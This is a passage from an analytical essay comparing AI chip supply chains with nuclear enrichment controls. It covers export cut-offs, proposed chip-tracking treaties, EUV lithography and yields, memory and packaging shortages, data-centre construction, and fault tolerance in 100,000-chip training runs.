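These figures apply only if every old chip keeps working, the developer neither smuggles in new chips nor finds another supplier, and the boom continues. A few years of slower building would make the decline much more gradual.

Stockpiling would not help much. At the faster rate, a buyer would need to have stockpiled nearly eleven times the leader's cluster before a cut-off to match the leader two years later. Belfield reaches the same conclusion for a slightly different reason: each generation of chips soon goes out of date. But leading chips stay in use for frontier training long enough that the buyer's main problem would be having too few of them.

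The decline is only relative, however. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year and the developer keeps up with them, after two years its old cluster could train a model that would have needed nine times as many chips at the start. The leader benefits from the same improvements, so the gap does not close. A cut-off can therefore keep a rival behind for as long as it lasts, but it can only briefly delay the rival from reaching a given level of capability.

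Centrifuges are nearly the reverse case. An enrichment plant that never grows can produce the same amount of bomb material every year, and a rival's larger plant does not reduce the danger of bombs made from that material.

### Agreements modelled on nuclear controls

Belfield's plan depends on buyers continuing to need new chips. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set safety rules for the largest training runs and check that countries followed them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. The nuclear treaty already has a similar rule for nuclear material and equipment.

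The scheme would start with a unique number for each chip and a register of owners, which at first would need reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. Random audits would come later, followed by chips whose location can be estimated from how quickly they respond to a signal. Belfield stresses that the scheme would affect fewer than one in 400,000 of the world's chips.

In effect, Belfield proposes placing on chips the kind of conditions that American law already places on reactor fuel. The nuclear exporters took years to agree on their conditions, but his scheme would need only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to agree.

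He admits that his agreement would encourage smuggling and domestic chipmaking, that countries might resent a division between those allowed the best chips and those refused them, and that China might see it as hostile. He replies that American export controls already shut China out, whereas his agreement would offer it a way back in. That is a fair point, though China would be rejoining on terms that other countries had written.

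The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute goes much further. It is meant to prevent superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and monitors those above 10^22. Governments would locate existing chips and track new ones, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

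The low limit of sixteen chips reflects how quickly larger clusters could reach the banned level. The 100,000-chip cluster in the example would take about seven hours, whereas sixteen H100s, also running at 40 per cent utilisation, would need about five years.

In this plan chips are much more like centrifuges than like uranium, because a data centre doing permitted work could quickly switch to a forbidden training run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the worry that breakout time would be too short. They write that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the coalition dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them. Their plan instead leaves the chips in place under inspection so that people can keep using the AI they already have.

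They would also restrict research on AI algorithms, which is perhaps the most drastic part of the plan. They estimate that without this restriction, the smallest cluster inspectors had to watch would shrink to a third of its size every year, until inspectors had to watch ordinary home computers. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

### Objections to the comparison

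The AI Frontiers commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the whole approach. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon, and that nobody can withhold its inputs the way governments withhold enriched uranium and plutonium. It cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, predicts that Chinese companies will eventually catch up, and notes that better algorithms can substitute for hardware.

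The evidence about chips is serious, but the commentary overstates the scarcity of nuclear material when it attributes nuclear control to "specialized minerals" that are not widely available. Uranium itself is not hard to get, as Libya's yellowcake imports showed. The ability to enrich it was scarce, but has become less so if Kemp is right about centrifuges. Yet most states still have no bomb, which suggests that treaties and motives account for much of nuclear control. They could matter for AI as well.

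AI Frontiers argues more convincingly that a country with one old, crude nuclear weapon is in a completely different position from a country with none, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. Falling to 9 per cent of the leader's compute would therefore hurt an AI developer, but a nuclear power might not worry very much if its arsenal fell to 9 per cent of a rival's. Chip controls can also achieve something without stopping every chip, and AI Frontiers accepts that they can gain time.

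Klyman and Piliero object that AI development is spread across private companies. They report that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. They would focus mostly on rules about how countries and companies use AI, though they agree that governments can control compute.

Hatz defends the comparison against critics like these. She argues that it can be useful without a close match, because it also supplies concepts such as deterrence and cautionary examples of failed policies. In her view, even finding out that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is informative. That is reasonable, but it makes the comparison very hard to refute, since any difference between the two fields then counts in its favour. A claim about who avoids which industrial work has to meet a stricter test.

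Most of these objections concern treaties and inspectors, and they do little to weaken the comparison between a chip factory and an enrichment plant. That comparison requires only that few companies can make the product and that buyers can get it without learning how to make it. Huang's remark that the Chinese can make chips for themselves challenges the comparison more directly, and the answer depends on how difficult chips are to manufacture.

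## How hard is the manufacturing that AI developers leave to other firms?

An AI developer with no suppliers would have to print patterns far too fine to print with visible light, run a factory where each wafer takes months to make, and make and attach the memory. No company does all of this today. The firms that do one part well took decades to learn how, and some of their strongest competitors gave up.

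### Inside an EUV machine

A factory builds a chip in layers. For each layer it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto the film from a master copy called a mask, and etches the pattern into the material underneath. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, gives the formula for the smallest feature (CD) that a machine can print:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

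Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how well the optics gather it, and k1 depends on how finely the factory has tuned the process. With a k1 of 0.3, which is good, the best machines of the older kind can print features of about 43 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), using light of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35. EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and can print features of about 12 nanometres, even with an NA of only 0.33. A factory without EUV can still make smaller features by printing one layer in several passes, but each extra pass takes time and adds another chance to misalign the pattern.

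No ordinary lamp gives off enough extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML's machine shoots droplets of molten tin into a vacuum chamber, about 50,000 a second, and hits each one twice with a laser. The first pulse flattens the droplet, and the second turns it into a plasma so hot that it emits EUV light. The laser comes from Trumpf, a German company. In April 2025 ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source, which it says took 25 years of engineering.

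Air and glass both absorb the light, so the whole process happens in a vacuum, with mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects only about 70 per cent of the light, so less than 3 per cent is left after ten mirrors. Carl Zeiss SMT, also German, is the only company that makes these optics for ASML. ASML says that Zeiss's capacity limits how many machines ASML can produce, and that it would "effectively cease" to be able to do business if Zeiss stopped supplying it for long.

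ASML buys about 80 per cent of its parts and materials from some 900 companies. Many EUV parts are so specialised that paying two companies to make the same one rarely makes economic sense. Nikon, the Japanese firm that still competes with ASML in older kinds of lithography, built trial EUV machines in the 2000s but later gave up on them.

ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025. Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* puts the revenue from them at €11.6 billion, or about €242 million each. Four of the 48 were a newer, more expensive model with a numerical aperture of 0.55, so the usual model costs somewhat less than the average. According to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, ASML told investors that its EUV revenue had grown by 39 per cent. The number of machines sold rose only from 44 to 48, so the average price rose by about 27 per cent in a year.

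Customers still need help using the machine after they buy it. ASML ships it in pieces, and engineers reassemble it in the customer's factory, where some of the final testing may also take place. About 10,000 of ASML's roughly 44,000 employees work in customer support, because chipmakers want their machines running day and night. AllMind's transcript *Q4 2025 ASML Holding NV Earnings Call* describes a training centre where an average of 400 employees a day practise on the same machines that customers have. ASML says that engineers with the right skills are scarce and that other industries usually cannot supply them.

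Even ASML can lose this kind of knowledge. It still supports a machine it introduced in the early 1990s. As the engineers who know that machine retire, ASML has had to recover old documents and reverse-engineer parts of its own design.

### Months of work on each wafer

Turning a blank wafer into finished chips can take up to six months and involves hundreds of steps, so even small error rates add up. If each of 700 steps ruined one chip in a thousand, about half the chips would fail. For 93 per cent to survive, each step could ruin only one chip in ten thousand.

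A dust particle too small to see can break a circuit, so factories filter their air continuously, staff wear suits that cover almost the whole body, and robots carry the wafers in sealed boxes. The water, gases and chemicals must also be extremely pure.

A clean factory can still make bad chips because its machines drift. Each layer must line up with the one below to within a few nanometres, and ASML's finance chief says a change of a thousandth of a degree may have "huge implications". Factories measure their wafers throughout the process and use the results to correct the settings for the next exposure. Lithography is the only step where they can make these corrections chip by chip. At other steps, such as etching, a wrong setting can affect the whole wafer.

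Engineers who change an early step may also wait months to learn whether the finished chips work. One of ASML's newest inspection machines scans wafers with 25 electron beams at once and can reveal some defects up to six weeks earlier than the electrical tests at the end of the line. Chipmakers are eager to buy machines that shorten the wait.

TSMC runs many versions of this process at once. In 2025, it used 305 manufacturing technologies to make 12,682 products for 534 customers.

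### Why an AI chip is harder to make than a phone chip

Yield is the share of manufactured chips that work. The simplest way to estimate it is to assume that defects fall on the wafer at random, like raindrops on paving stones. If there are D defects per square centimetre on average and a chip has an area of A, the average chip has A × D defects. The chance that a particular chip has none is

yield = e^(−A × D)

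where e is about 2.718. Now compare a phone chip of 1 square centimetre with an AI chip of 8, which is roughly the size of Nvidia's H100 and close to the largest that an EUV machine can print in one piece. A standard wafer, 30 centimetres across, has room for about 640 of the small chips or 64 of the large ones.

| Defects per cm² | Phone chip yield | Working phone chips per wafer | AI chip yield | Working AI chips per wafer |
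|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 74% | 474 | 9% | 6 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 579 | 45% | 29 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 609 | 67% | 43 |

Reducing the defects from 0.3 to 0.1 gives the phone company 22 per cent more chips and the AI company about five times as many as before. A factory that is good at making phone chips could therefore be nearly useless for large AI chips.

Real yields of large chips are higher than this, partly because defects tend to cluster and partly because designers plan for them. The H100 has 144 processing blocks, but Nvidia sells it with at most 132 switched on, so a chip with a damaged block can still be sold. If every chip could survive one defect, the yield at 0.1 defects per square centimetre would be e^(−0.8) × (1 + 0.8), or 81 per cent instead of 45. The true gain is smaller because some defects hit parts of the chip that have no spare.

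Chipmakers reduce defects through practice, which requires making a lot of chips. A fault that ruins one chip in 500 will probably not show up in a batch of 100, but it will almost certainly show up in a batch of several thousand. Engineers then have to work out which of the hundreds of steps caused it. The company that makes the most wafers sees the most faults, so it can usually improve its yield fastest, which brings it more orders.

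TSMC describes this sequence for its newest generation of chips, which it calls 2-nanometre, though such names no longer measure anything on the chip. In 2025 the work moved from "baseline consolidation" (getting a stable process) to "yield enhancement", and volume production began the same year. A central research organisation develops each new process, but engineers in the factories keep improving it afterwards. Much of what they learn is tacit. They can write down a machine's settings more easily than they can explain which of a dozen slightly odd readings is worth worrying about.

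### Memory and packaging

High-bandwidth memory adds another set of risks. The manufacturer grinds memory chips until they are thinner than a human hair, stacks them eight, twelve or more high, and connects them through thousands of vertical wires. If each of twelve layers goes on correctly 99 per cent of the time, only 89 per cent of the stacks will work.

Packaging brings further losses. With eight stacks of memory and the same 99 per cent success rate for each, 92 per cent of the finished assemblies would work. Failures at this late stage are the most expensive because one bad stack can waste a good processor and seven good stacks.

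TSMC offers several versions of its main packaging method, CoWoS. One replaces the single large sheet of silicon under the chips with small silicon bridges set into a different base, which allows bigger assemblies. TSMC expected several products with larger bases to enter volume production in 2026.

Even companies with long experience in ordinary memory can struggle to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Samsung has made memory chips for about four decades, but its twelve-layer version of one generation of HBM reportedly didn't meet Nvidia's requirements until 2025, well after the version from its smaller rival SK Hynix.

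### What the suppliers spend

| Company | Main work | Employees | Research spending | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Lithography machines | More than 44,000 | €4.7 billion (2025) | €1.6 billion (2025) |
| TSMC | Chip factories and packaging | More than 80,000 | NT$246 billion, about $8 billion (2025) | $52–56 billion (plan for 2026) |
| Nvidia | Chip design | About 42,000 | $12.9 billion (financial year 2025) | $3.2 billion (financial year 2025) |

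TSMC's capital spending is far larger than the others'. The figure for 2026 is the plan it announced that January, as reported in 3DTested's *TSMC 'very nervous' about AI bubble concerns despite another record-setting quarter*. It had spent $101 billion over the previous three years, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's call with investors. TSMC has also announced plans to spend $165 billion in Arizona on six chip factories, two packaging plants and a research centre, an average of about $18 billion each.

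The Manhattan Project cost $1.89 billion, or roughly $35 billion at today's prices. TSMC planned to spend more than that in 2026 alone. But the comparison exaggerates TSMC's relative effort, because the wartime American economy was much smaller and TSMC builds for hundreds of customers, many of them unconnected to AI. Processors for AI and other high-performance computing brought in 58 per cent of its revenue in 2025.

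A more useful measure of difficulty is how small a plant can be. Kemp thought that a centrifuge plant able to supply one bomb a year might cost as little as $20 million. Someone who wanted only a few thousand leading-edge chips would still need an EUV machine, a working process and people who had learned to raise the yield. On this measure, making advanced chips is clearly harder than enriching uranium with centrifuges. The comparison with Oak Ridge is less clear, because its builders had never seen a working plant of the kind they were building.

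### Experienced firms that ran into trouble

*AI Ascendancy* (Schaub, Sreedharan and Zhang, 2024) counted only three companies that could make chips anywhere near the leading edge: TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Intel had led the industry for most of its history. It planned to introduce its 10-nanometre generation in about 2016 but did not sell it in large volumes until 2019. It had tried to shrink the circuits a great deal in one go without EUV, so some layers needed five or six passes, and the yield was poor. In July 2020 it announced that the yield of its next generation was also about a year behind target.

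Intel fell behind TSMC despite having money and foresight. It had supported EUV research since the 1990s and helped pay for ASML's work, but it sold no EUV-made processors until 2023, several years after TSMC's customers did. Intel's factory business lost more than $13 billion in 2024, and the US government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the company the following year. Its latest process, 18A, went into volume production in 2025, and laptop processors made with it went on sale in January 2026. This puts Intel back near the leading edge, although it has also paid TSMC to make some of its processors.

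GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7-nanometre generation in August 2018 for a different reason. It did not expect enough customers to justify the cost of producing those chips in volume. The company had inherited factories and engineers from two experienced chipmakers, AMD and IBM, and was owned by an Abu Dhabi government fund. It had even begun to install EUV equipment at its plant in New York State. AMD moved its leading products to TSMC. In 2026 GlobalFoundries still makes older types of chips, for products including cars and phones, and has not returned to the leading edge.

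At 29 working chips per wafer, a cluster of 100,000 AI chips needs about 3,450 wafers. TSMC planned its first Arizona factory to process 20,000 wafers a month, so it could handle that order in about five days. Even a million chips would take less than two months. An AI developer that owned a factory of that size would need other customers for most of the year, or very expensive equipment would stand idle.

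TSMC's Arizona factory tested whether the company could repeat its success outside Taiwan. TSMC announced the factory in 2020 and expected to start production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed the start to 2025, saying it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment. It brought in technicians from Taiwan, which annoyed local building unions. Production began in late 2024, slightly ahead of the revised schedule, and a TSMC executive said the yield was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable factories in Taiwan.

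So TSMC could move its skill to another country, but it did so by sending its own people and using a process they already knew. The move is also incomplete. The Arizona factory produced its first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips in October 2025, but the chips still needed packaging in Taiwan. As of early 2026, TSMC expected its second Arizona factory to start production in 2027.

### Coordination without a project director

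Chipmakers and their suppliers coordinate through contracts and through plans that they show each other years in advance. Nobody runs the whole industry as General Groves ran the Manhattan Project. TSMC cannot order ASML to build more machines, and ASML cannot order Zeiss to make more mirrors. ASML bases its research on the chips that its customers intend to make, and its senior managers regularly review the technology with the customers' senior managers. It gives its own suppliers its sales outlook, audits them, and sometimes pays for their research. In 2012 three customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, took on some of the risk of developing EUV by buying shares in ASML and contributing to its research budget.

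Companies divide the work mainly because the fixed costs are so high. About five chipmakers buy nearly all of ASML's EUV machines. If each developed its own, it would have to repeat much of ASML's research to build perhaps ten a year. The same logic applies to Zeiss's mirrors and TSMC's factories. The European Union and its members also subsidise joint research projects, and both ASML and TSMC work with imec, a Belgian research centre.

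As a result, the work is spread across many countries. ASML has factories in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. Schaub and colleagues found that Japan supplied much of the equipment for testing finished chips, while China led in critical minerals. Trade across any of these borders could be disrupted. ASML's machines contain magnets made with rare earths, so in early 2024 the company began preparing for Chinese limits on them. China introduced restrictions the next year.

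Supply grows slowly when every customer wants more at once. In October 2026 ASML warned that its planned output would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028 (Euronews, *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up*, 2026). It had planned to raise capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 per cent in 2028 (Gore-Langton, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, 2026). Together, these increases would raise capacity by 69 per cent in two years, but customers were still increasing their forecasts. Some were eager to place orders for 2030 (Shilov, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026).

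The companies have good reason to be careful. New factories take so long that, according to VectorShift's summary, TSMC expects its current spending to increase output only in 2028 and 2029. If demand has fallen by then, TSMC bears the loss. Its chief executive said in January 2026 that careless investment "would be a disaster for TSMC for sure". A government in a hurry can accept wasted investment, as the US Army did when it paid for several enrichment methods at once.

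On the other hand, mistakes are much easier to detect in a commercial supply chain. Nobody in Iraq's secret programme could tell Jafar that he had picked the wrong device. A chipmaker's customers test what they receive and can take their business elsewhere, as AMD did when GlobalFoundries pulled out. Nobody had to predict in 2015 whether Intel or TSMC would be ahead ten years later. This check is weakest where there is only one supplier, as with EUV machines.

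Private firms have some of the same management problems as state laboratories. Hymans argued that engineers perform best when they control their own work, and ASML's engineers have complained that slow internal procedures keep them from engineering. In January 2026 ASML announced a reorganisation that could cut about 1,700 jobs, mostly in management, while creating new ones for engineers.

Whether this manufacturing is easier than a state programme depends on how much time there is. Commercial firms have kept solving very hard problems for decades, even as governments changed and some of the firms failed, and it is hard to imagine a single ministry doing as well. But they took about twenty years to turn EUV from a research project into a machine for mass production, while the Manhattan Project produced a bomb in less than four. When Groves ran short of machinists, he could have them taken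 from other war work, whereas ASML can offer Zeiss a larger order but must then wait for it to hire and train people.

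## What industrial work is left to a developer that buys its chips?

An AI developer that can buy all the chips it can afford still has to get them delivered, house them in a building with enough electricity, and keep them working together for months. Other companies will do much of this for a fee, and some leading developers train on clusters they don't own. But the developer still has to decide how much compute it will need in two years and know what to do when a training run on 100,000 chips goes wrong.

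### Getting a place in the queue

A developer that orders from Nvidia does not have to deal with TSMC. Nvidia forecasts demand, reserves factory time and buys memory for all its customers together. It has told investors that it sometimes places orders it cannot cancel, or pays deposits, to secure capacity. Nvidia bears the cost of unsold stock if it orders too much, and its customers have to wait for chips if it orders too little.

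Packaging, the step in which TSMC joins processors to their memory, was one of the tightest points in the chip supply in 2026. TSMC's chief executive told investors in July that capacity was "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that supply had not eased by September and that TSMC's two most advanced manufacturing generations were also in short supply. Nvidia and Apple still took most of the capacity, though Amazon's chip-design arm, Annapurna, had gained a larger share of one generation.

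TSMC is expanding as fast as its own suppliers allow. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) reports that TSMC plans to double its packaging capacity, from about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028. The packaging machines take at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026). In the meantime TSMC can charge more, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* suggests it may.

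A single developer's order is small beside these totals. If each packaging wafer holds 16 large processors, 130,000 wafers a month are enough for about 2.1 million processors, and a cluster of 100,000 chips takes up about a day and a half of TSMC's output. TSMC could easily package that many, but the developer has to compete with other buyers for the capacity.

Memory is also in short supply. The three companies that make nearly all high-bandwidth memory also make much of the ordinary memory in phones and computers. One of them, Micron, said in September 2026 that an AI memory shortage had pushed the market towards long-term deals, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication. Such deals favour buyers that can commit large sums years ahead. A small developer can't do that, so it depends on commitments made by Nvidia or a cloud company.

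Developers that rent chips also have to wait for them. In the spring of 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that even 64 of Nvidia's older H100 or H200 chips were hard to rent. Half the providers SemiAnalysis asked had sold out. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September, and some renters were subletting part of their clusters.

### If shipments from Taiwan stopped

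TSMC makes most of its AI chips in Taiwan, so a blockade, a war or a severe earthquake could stop deliveries to nearly every developer at once. Its factories in Arizona only partly reduce the risk, because some of their wafers still have to cross the Pacific for packaging. AsiaAI.FYI reports that Nvidia and the large cloud companies are looking for packaging capacity at Amkor, an American company, and UMC. This may shorten the wait for packaging, but UMC is also Taiwanese, and packaging plants in any country still need wafers.

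A developer would suffer less from such a stoppage than from being cut off alone, which could leave it with perhaps a tenth of the leader's compute after two years. If nobody could buy chips, the leading clusters would stop growing too, and each developer would roughly keep its place. Developers still waiting for a large delivery would lose the most. Chinese developers would be a partial exception because Huawei's chips come from a separate manufacturing chain, though a war over Taiwan would presumably disrupt that chain too.

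With no second supplier to turn to, a developer can do very little about this risk except take delivery early.

### How fast can a developer build a site?

The best-known construction record belongs to xAI, the developer of the Grok models and now part of SpaceX. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory*, the company built its Colossus cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, in four months, after others had said it would take 24. It then doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in another 92 days.

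xAI did not start with an empty field. Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* explains that it took over a vacant Electrolux appliance factory, and often brought in power faster than the local grid could supply it. When Epoch AI estimates construction times from satellite images, it normally allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. xAI's first stage took about 122 days. That is fast, but much less astonishing if one remembers that the roof was already there.

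Later projects better show the usual pace. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites SemiAnalysis's finding that xAI's second Memphis site reached 200 megawatts in six months, while comparable clusters built by companies such as Oracle and Crusoe took around 15 months. Among the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, some of which were unfinished at the time, the time from the start of construction to 1 gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years.

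Projects also fall behind schedule. Epoch AI expected Meta's Prometheus site to pass 1 gigawatt in May 2026, but by July it put the site's computing equipment at only 676 megawatts. That figure excludes cooling and other overheads, but they would have to add nearly half as much again for the site to reach 1 gigawatt, so it was probably late.

Electricity is the hardest input to obtain quickly. Bisnow reports that Colossus has a capacity of 300 megawatts, or about 1,500 watts for each of 200,000 chips. An H100 draws at most 700 watts, and the rest goes to the other parts of the servers, the network and the cooling, or is spare capacity. Three hundred megawatts is about a third of the output of a large nuclear reactor, and a developer needs it at a single site.

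The network needs as much planning as the power supply. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's network. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs does not fit in one building. A message to a chip in a nearby rack takes 7 times as long as one to a chip in the same rack, and a message to another building takes 30 times as long. Meta's engineers therefore divide the work so that chips that constantly exchange data are close together and only less urgent traffic travels between buildings. The layout has to suit the software, although a construction company can lay the cables.

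### Keeping 100,000 chips working together

In a normal training run, each chip does part of a calculation and then exchanges results with the others before any can continue, so if one chip fails, they all stop. The software regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model, called a checkpoint, and after a failure all the chips restart from the latest checkpoint.

Large training runs are routinely interrupted. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-chip cluster, repeats Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 chips in 2024. In a later Meta job on about 32,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. Hardware caused 78 per cent of them. High-bandwidth memory was the most common cause, at 23 per cent, so the buyer still has to deal with some of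 the difficulty of making it.

If each server holds eight chips and failures rise in proportion to the size of the cluster, these rates can be scaled up.

| Basis | Time between interruptions | Same rate at 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, up to 16,384 chips | 3.1 hours | 30 minutes |
| Later Meta job, about 32,000 chips | 2.6 hours | 50 minutes |
| Meta's own figure for 100,000 chips | 18 minutes | 18 minutes |

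The 18-minute figure is surprisingly bad, implying a failure rate nearly three times what Meta's previous job would suggest. Salpekar and colleagues call it an estimate in one place and production data in another. Larger clusters may fail in additional ways, but the exact number deserves some caution because a lot depends on it.

The share of time a cluster spends on useful training is roughly

(time between failures − time lost per failure) / time between failures

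Meta's engineers found that restarting at this scale took up to 10 minutes, even after much work to shorten it. If each restart takes 10 minutes, a failure every 18 minutes leaves 8 minutes for useful work, or 44 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent if failures came every 50 minutes.

Restarting takes so long because the software has to find a replacement for the failed machine, reconnect every chip to the others and load the checkpoint. Reconnecting took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step afterwards can take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal one.

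Meta's solution is to train several copies of the model at once on different data and regularly combine what they have learned. When a chip fails, only its own copy stops. That copy loads a recent checkpoint from the other copies while they continue training, contributes nothing to the next exchange, and is identical to them afterwards. In a test on 98,000 chips, this cut the time lost per failure from 10 minutes to 3, which the engineers say raises the useful share to 80 per cent.

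A run that would take 90 days on a cluster that never failed would take about 204 days at 44 per cent and 112 days at 80 per cent. Two developers with the same chips could therefore finish three months apart because one had better software. It is less certain that the new method produces an equally good model, because the engineers tested that on only 256 chips and extrapolated.

Some faults do not stop the run. A damaged chip can return wrong answers without an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Google estimated that this happened every week or two while training its Gemini models. In Meta's job on 32,000 chips, numerical faults of this general kind caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven servers, in investigations lasting from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring numbers out of the model's two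 trillion had suddenly become enormous.

Developers have become much better at limiting the training time lost to failures. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a review which found that failures took up 56 per cent of the training time for OPT-175B, a Meta model of 2022. The later job on 32,000 chips lost only 3 to 5 per cent. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, kept 9,600 chips doing useful work for 97 per cent of a three-month period, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). These studies may define lost time differently, but the improvement is too large for that to explain it.

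Companies do much of this work with tools they wrote themselves. One Meta program monitors the traffic between chips to identify the chip that is holding up the others. When engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, the program identified the faulty server in 97.8 per cent of cases.

Ordinary repairs need fewer rare skills but many workers. ReviveMoE also reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, and that only the vendor could do many of the repairs. If those rates applied to whole servers, a cluster of 12,500 servers would have 250 to 625 to repair each month.

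### What can a developer hand over by renting?

Developers already leave much of the industrial work to other companies, which own some of the largest sites they use. Amazon owns the New Carlisle site in Indiana that Anthropic uses, and Oracle owns OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceX, the parent of a direct competitor. The owners hire builders, electricians and specialist data-centre companies.

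| Task | Who can do it | What the developer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Securing chips and memory | Nvidia or a cloud company | Forecast its needs and commit the money |
| Land, power and cooling | Cloud and construction companies | Agree on size, place and date |
| Replacing failed parts | The operator of the site | Notice when a run is slow or wrong |
| Running the training | Partly, suppliers of standard software | Divide up the model, save it, restart it and check the results |
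| Choosing the data and the model's design | Nobody, for a frontier model | Nearly all of it |

The work in the first row is harder than it may look, because a developer that signs up for several years of compute is betting on its future income. Renting too much means paying for idle chips, and a developer that rents too little cannot get more at short notice in a year like 2026.

The division of labour is a little like the one at Hanford, where the Army hired DuPont to build and run the plant but still had to choose the methods. One difference is that a cloud company has usually built a similar cluster before. Another is that a site's owner and tenant have to work together daily, because the hardware, the network or the tenant's program may be slowing a training run, and neither side can always tell which.

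### Designing a chip without making it

Some developers do one step of chip production themselves, which is design. Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom. Amazon designs its Trainium chips through Annapurna, a company it bought in 2015. In October 2025 OpenAI and Broadcom announced plans for chips that OpenAI would design and Broadcom would help develop, in quantities that would draw 10 gigawatts of power.

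A developer that commissions its own chip decides which calculations the chip should do fastest, how much memory it needs and how it connects to other chips. A partner such as Broadcom can turn those decisions into a layout that a factory can use, supply standard circuits such as those that move data on and off the chip, and manage the order with the factory. The developer gets a chip that suits its models without needing an EUV machine or staff who can run one.

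A developer that designs its own chips still buys the manufacturing, memory and packaging, mostly from the same companies that supply Nvidia. In effect, it stops waiting for Nvidia's chips and starts competing for capacity at TSMC, where Nvidia is one of the two biggest customers. Amazon's larger share of TSMC capacity in September 2026 shows that a chip designer with enough money can gain priority. But the designer or its partner now has to forecast demand, as Nvidia did before, and pay for any chips that nobody needs.

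Developers design their own chips largely to save money. Nvidia kept about 75 cents of every dollar of sales as gross profit in its 2025 financial year. Suppose that designing a chip and writing its software costs $1 billion, and that each chip costs $10,000 less than Nvidia's equivalent. The design pays for itself after 100,000 chips. Broadcom shipped about eight times that many for Google in one quarter of 2026, so Google can easily justify the expense. A developer that needs only 50,000 chips would lose money on its own design, and would do better to rent Google's or Amazon's chips.

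### Musk's plan for a chip factory

Elon Musk's companies want to go further and make chips themselves. *Inside Terafab* (Yu, 2026) describes a $16.8 billion plan for a manufacturing complex to supply Tesla, SpaceX and xAI. If the plan works, xAI will be the first leading AI developer whose parent company helps run an advanced chip factory.

Accounts of its progress differ. In August 2026 a Russian news report, *Началось строительство гигантского Terafab* (Jin, 2026), said that construction had begun and that investment could eventually reach $119 billion. In October *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (Frank, 2026) still called it a proposed facility. These descriptions could both be accurate if site work has started but most of the factory is still only planned. Later in October, *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026) gave a target of 2027 for test chips.

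The initial $16.8 billion is slightly less than the average cost of one of TSMC's planned Arizona plants. But Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* puts the planned manufacturing space at 100 million square feet, about 50 times the ground that the K-25 enrichment plant covered.

Elon Musk's Terafab project has allied itself with Intel and hired a director who spent nearly 18 years there, according to TechNews' *聘英特爾 18 年資歷經理人任總監，Elon Musk 千億美元 Terafab 計畫展開* (2026), a Taiwanese report. This is a sensible way to acquire tacit knowledge of chipmaking, though Intel's own struggles with yield show that such knowledge does not guarantee success.

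Speed will be the main difficulty. xAI filled a vacant factory with servers in four months because the servers worked on arrival. TSMC needed more than four years from announcing its first Arizona factory to starting production, even though it already knew the process. A 2027 test chip is possible, especially if Intel supplies the process. But a test chip would be very weak evidence about yield, and Terafab will also have to wait behind other buyers for ASML's machines. Until Terafab produces chips in volume, xAI has to buy them, as other developers do.

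### China's empty data centres

China's recent data-centre construction suggests that buying hardware is not enough. Chinese local governments and companies announced more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024 and had finished at least 150 by the end of 2024, according to TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers*, which draws on an investigation by *MIT Technology Review*. Many of the new centres had few users.

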